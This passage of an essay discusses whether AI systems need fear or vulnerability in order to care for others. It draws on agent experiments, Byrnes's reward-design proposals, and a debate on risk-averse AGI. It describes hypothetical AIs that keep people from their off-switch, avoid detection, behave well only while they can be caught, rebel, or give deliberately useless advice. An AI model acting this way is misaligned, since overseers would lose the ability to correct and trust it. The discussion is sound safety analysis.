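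| What the agent had | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred knowledge of the partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Shared drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Again, knowing about the partner's hunger made little difference unless the agent had a reason to relieve it. Agents with a shared drive did fairly well even when they had never learned to read expressions, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain.

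These results support the claim of Christov-Moore and colleagues that recognizing distress is not enough. They also show that vulnerability is not enough, since every agent had its own energy to protect. The difference came from a term that the researchers had written into the reward by hand. Yoshida and Man had already concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

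The experiments leave open whether vulnerability is needed. Testing this would require an agent driven only by its partner's distress. It would have nothing of its own to protect, but it would still have a reason to pass food. An agent's own energy might help it learn to read expressions, much as Marsh thinks people use their own fear to recognize fear in others. But a machine could also learn to read expressions from many examples of other agents.

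Giving a machine a stake in its own survival also creates a danger. Mind Matters (2020) quotes Man and Damasio's hope that a robot concerned with its survival would find creative solutions to problems its designers had not foreseen. Such a robot might treat being switched off as a problem and solve it by keeping people away from the switch. Similarly, Crable says that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection.

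Another concern is the machine's own welfare. *Artificial consciousness* describes a robot that the researcher Minoru Asada gave a model of the nervous system for pain, so that it might come to share the pain of others. The same review mentions a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. Damasio's approach might work only by creating such a machine.

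### Caring as a reward of its own

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, thinks caring could come from specific reward signals instead. He studies how to make a "brain-like AGI" safe. Such a machine, still hypothetical, would learn in much the same way as the human brain. Its programmers would write a reward function, the rule that determines what counts as good or bad for the machine. Innate drives play a similar role in people, making food rewarding when they are hungry and pain unpleasant.

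In July 2026, Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considered what to put in that reward function. He assumed that someone had already built a brain-like AGI, that it would lie and cheat without any concern for people, and that its builders had asked him how to fix it. His starting point was two signals that he thinks explain much of human kindness:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that a friend is feeling bad.
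- Approval Reward works in the same way when the friend is thinking about *you*. It makes people want others to like and admire them, and it eventually gives rise to pride in being a certain kind of person.

Suppose an AGI is helping a lonely man. Sympathy Reward would make it want him to cheer up, even if a neighbor cheered him up, while Approval Reward would make it want him to be grateful for its help. Neither signal requires the AGI to fear anything. Sympathy Reward is close to the shared drive in Yoshida and Man's experiments, so the two lines of work give largely the same explanation of what produces helping.

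Sympathy Reward by itself could go badly wrong, because an AGI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would counteract this, because it leads people to follow norms and respect what others want for their own lives. He is much less sure how the two would work together in a machine.

The signals would also have to respond to the right beings. Faces, voices and ways of walking help trigger people's sympathy, so people usually care about their families and not about bacteria. An AGI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend its time on the welfare of teddy bears. Even someone who can feel sympathy may learn to ignore another person's suffering because ignoring it feels better, and a machine with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive.

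Leaving fear out might also weaken sympathy less directly. In an earlier account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) proposed that the brain first learns to recognize feelings in its own body. When a person notices someone else, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, and the same machinery registers how the other person seems to feel. If that person is a friend, their pleasure then feels good and their displeasure feels bad. An AGI that had never been afraid might be unable to recognize fear in others this way.

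Byrnes raises this worry about leaving out any major human emotion. He was mainly thinking of spite, which he would like to omit, and he suggests that an AGI might need such an emotion at a very low level or only during training. An AGI given fear in this way would be a little like S.M., who was afraid of some things as a child. Another option is to let the AGI learn about human emotions from videos, then find its concept of fear and connect it to the reward function. Byrnes leans toward this approach but does not know whether it would work.

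The loss might not matter much in any case. In Byrnes's model, compassion comes from a signal of whether another person feels good or bad, and an AGI could learn about feeling bad without experiencing fear. It might misunderstand a terrified person but still want that person to feel better.

### Why fear of being caught isn't kindness

Byrnes rejects the hope that fear of punishment would make an AGI behave well even if it did not care about people, writing that "risk-aversion is a very different thing from niceness." An AGI that only feared being caught would behave well while people could catch it, and would wait for a plan that left it little to fear.

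Lykken's account of how children learn restraint has the same weakness, but most children never become powerful enough to escape every possible punishment, whereas a very capable AGI might.

A commenter on Byrnes's post defended risk-aversion, drawing on a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The commenter argued that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small but certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, whatever its other goals. People could then secure its cooperation with a small payment.

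Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks its AI how to stop someone else from releasing a dangerous AI. The company's AI has three choices. It can rebel, with a 50 percent chance of getting everything it wants and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. It can offer a plan that sounds good but won't work, and collect a small payment before the catastrophe. Or it can give honest advice, which prevents the catastrophe only if people act on it.

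If people have no more than a 50 percent chance of acting on the honest advice, even a very risk-averse AI would do better to rebel. Rebellion would be no more likely than honesty to end in catastrophe, and success would bring a bigger prize. A strong preference for safe rewards could also make the AI choose the useless plan, because the payment for it is certain. The commenter answered with figures in which honest work almost always succeeded. So the disagreement depends partly on how hard the problem is and whether people would listen, not just on the AI's attitude to risk.

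### Unequal power and pride

Byrnes worries that Approval Reward may depend on fear of exposure too. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he often imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because someone might catch him. An AGI far more capable than any human could tell lies that nobody would discover, so it might stop being honest. It might also find that the easiest way to win people's admiration was to brainwash them.

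He also sets out the opposing case. People sometimes care how they would look to a fictional character or a religious figure, whom they cannot deceive or brainwash. On reflection, he notices that he would hate to be caught in a lie even if the other person did not mind, but that he is hardly bothered when people dislike him for an opinion he is sure of. He seems to care about *being* honest, which is part of how he sees himself.

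Lykken similarly hoped that pride could restrain fearless children, although Costello and colleagues found little support for this in adults. Byrnes's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most people and risk-averse about failing to live up to his standards. If pride keeps him honest partly because he dreads shame, an AGI without anything like dread might have the same pride but be less restrained by it.

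How an AGI developed its pride would also matter. If it learned to value honesty because people praised it for being honest, it might learn only to seem honest, which earns the same praise and is probably easier to learn. Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that grows from something the AGI already enjoys. A person who hates being confused and loves working things out may come to admire others who think clearly, and then take pride in thinking clearly and telling people the truth. He would like to build an AGI with this kind of temperament.

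He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires them in the right way. He calls the resulting plan his favorite but expects it to fail. The plan concerns honesty more than kindness, and a scrupulously honest AGI might still harm people after telling them exactly what it was going to do.

### What arousal does in Byrnes's model

In Byrnes's 2024 model, the strength of compassion depends on bodily arousal, which makes it harder for a designer to remove fear and keep Sympathy Reward. When someone notices another person, arousal can jump within a fraction of a second, and the size of the jump reflects how important the encounter feels. The brain uses this to turn the compassion response up or down. That is why, in Byrnes's example, he reacts more to his boss's feelings than to his neighbor's, even though he feels friendly toward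 both.

Skin conductance, one of the measures of arousal he mentions, is slow, but it is the one on which psychopathic and bold people most often react weakly to a threat. If their arousal is weak in general, then under the model other people's feelings should affect them less. But someone who sweats less while waiting for a shock may still be moved when a friend bursts into tears.

Low arousal might also change what a person wants from others. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts to people until they look her in the eye or speak to her. They are usually thinking about her then, so her brain mostly learns to seek their good opinion. She gets less practice at caring how they feel when they aren't paying attention to her. He therefore guesses that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, have a stronger drive for status *relative to* their compassion.

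He did not check this prediction and does not consider it a strong one. The correlation of −.09 between fearless dominance and empathy is in the direction one might expect, but it does not measure the balance between compassion and a wish for status. Researchers would need to measure both in the same people, along with their arousal in ordinary social situations.

Fear is only one source of arousal in the model. Meeting someone you greatly admire, or someone who could change your life, can be exciting. Byrnes also thinks people may have an innate reaction to very tall people, who could beat them up, though that reaction does look like fear. An AGI without fear might therefore get the scaling it needs from interest, admiration or affection.

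These substitutes may not be enough when power is very unequal. In the model, arousal reflects how much an encounter matters to a person, and a very powerful AGI might have little to gain or lose from any one human. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared whether a four-year-old who idolized him admired him. People might be in the four-year-old's position with an AGI. Even if its designers had copied the human mechanism perfectly, its sympathy could be weak because people could not help or harm it.

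A designer would not have to copy this part. The reward function could instead scale sympathy by how much is at stake for the other person, so that a patient who might die would matter more than one with a sore throat. It could also make paying attention to people rewarding in itself, which Byrnes suggests for other reasons. Either could do what arousal does without requiring fear, but the AGI would still need to judge correctly what was at stake for someone and keep paying attention when doing so was unpleasant.

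### A worked illustration

A simple sum shows how fear of punishment, caring and arousal could combine. The numbers are invented, and no real mind or machine need work this way. Suppose an AGI will harm someone whenever the result of this sum is above zero:

Net value = gain − (probability of punishment × cost of punishment) − (arousal multiplier × weight of caring)

At first, the AGI would gain 10 from the harm and lose 20 if punished, the probability of punishment is 0.4, caring has a weight of 5, and the arousal multiplier is 1.

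| Situation | Sum | Net value | Does it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 − 8 − 5 | −3 | No |
| Starting point without caring | 10 − 8 − 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Probability of punishment falls to 0.01 | 10 − 0.2 − 5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Caring then rises to 12 | 10 − 0.2 − 12 | −2.2 | No |
| Arousal multiplier then falls to 0 | 10 − 0.2 − 0 | 9.8 | Yes |

At the starting point, the AGI behaves well only because punishment and caring work together. An observer could easily mistake it for a kind machine until punishment becomes unlikely. It then needs to care almost twice as much (9.8 instead of 5) to hold back.

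With caring at 12, the AGI would hold back from harm even if punishment were impossible, but only while the arousal multiplier stays above about 0.82. If designers removed fear and this also reduced the multiplier by a fifth, an AGI that had seemed safe would become dangerous.

An AGI without fear could still weigh how likely and how severe a punishment would be when deciding what to do, just as Schmauk's psychopaths avoided losing money without seeming to fear shocks. It might therefore be easy to deter while people had power over it.

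Designers also couldn't safely make the weight of caring as large as they liked. In Byrnes's view, Sympathy Reward that was too strong would overwhelm the AGI's other motives and lead back to the heroin drips. He thinks there should be a middle range where it matters without taking over, but he doesn't know where that range is. The size of the gain matters too. If an AGI stood to gain 1,000 from a harmful act, a caring weight of 12 would make almost no difference. Pride might help here if the AGI refused to trade honesty for any gain.

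### What language models can add

Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text, much of which describes frightened people. To predict it well, a model needs some internal representation of fear, at least as something that affects what characters say and do. Researchers could look for a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads frightening passages but not similar calm ones, then strengthen or weaken it. If weakening it made the model reckless but left it just as considerate, fear and concern for others would be at least partly separate in that model.

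Such a result would still be hard to interpret. A model can represent a character's terror without having anything of its own to protect, as a novelist can write about a drowning man while safe at a desk. Changing the pattern might also change which kind of character the model was imitating. Callous people in fiction are often fearless, so the two traits could occur together in a language model because they do in stories.

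Research on personality in these models shows how easily it can change. Crable describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, who prompts chatbots to take on psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personalities. The chatbots do so readily and often become darker than she asked. When she asks for an extremely kind personality, the result is closer to neutral. A model told that Paris was the capital of Germany suddenly produced racist remarks and talked about killing people. None of these prompts took away anything like fear, so a lack of fear cannot explain the changes.

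Findings like these are directly relevant to language models and would be relevant to an AGI built from one. They are much less relevant to the brain-like AGI that Byrnes has in mind. That AGI might also learn what fear is by watching people, but whether it cared about a frightened person would depend mainly on what its programmers had made rewarding.
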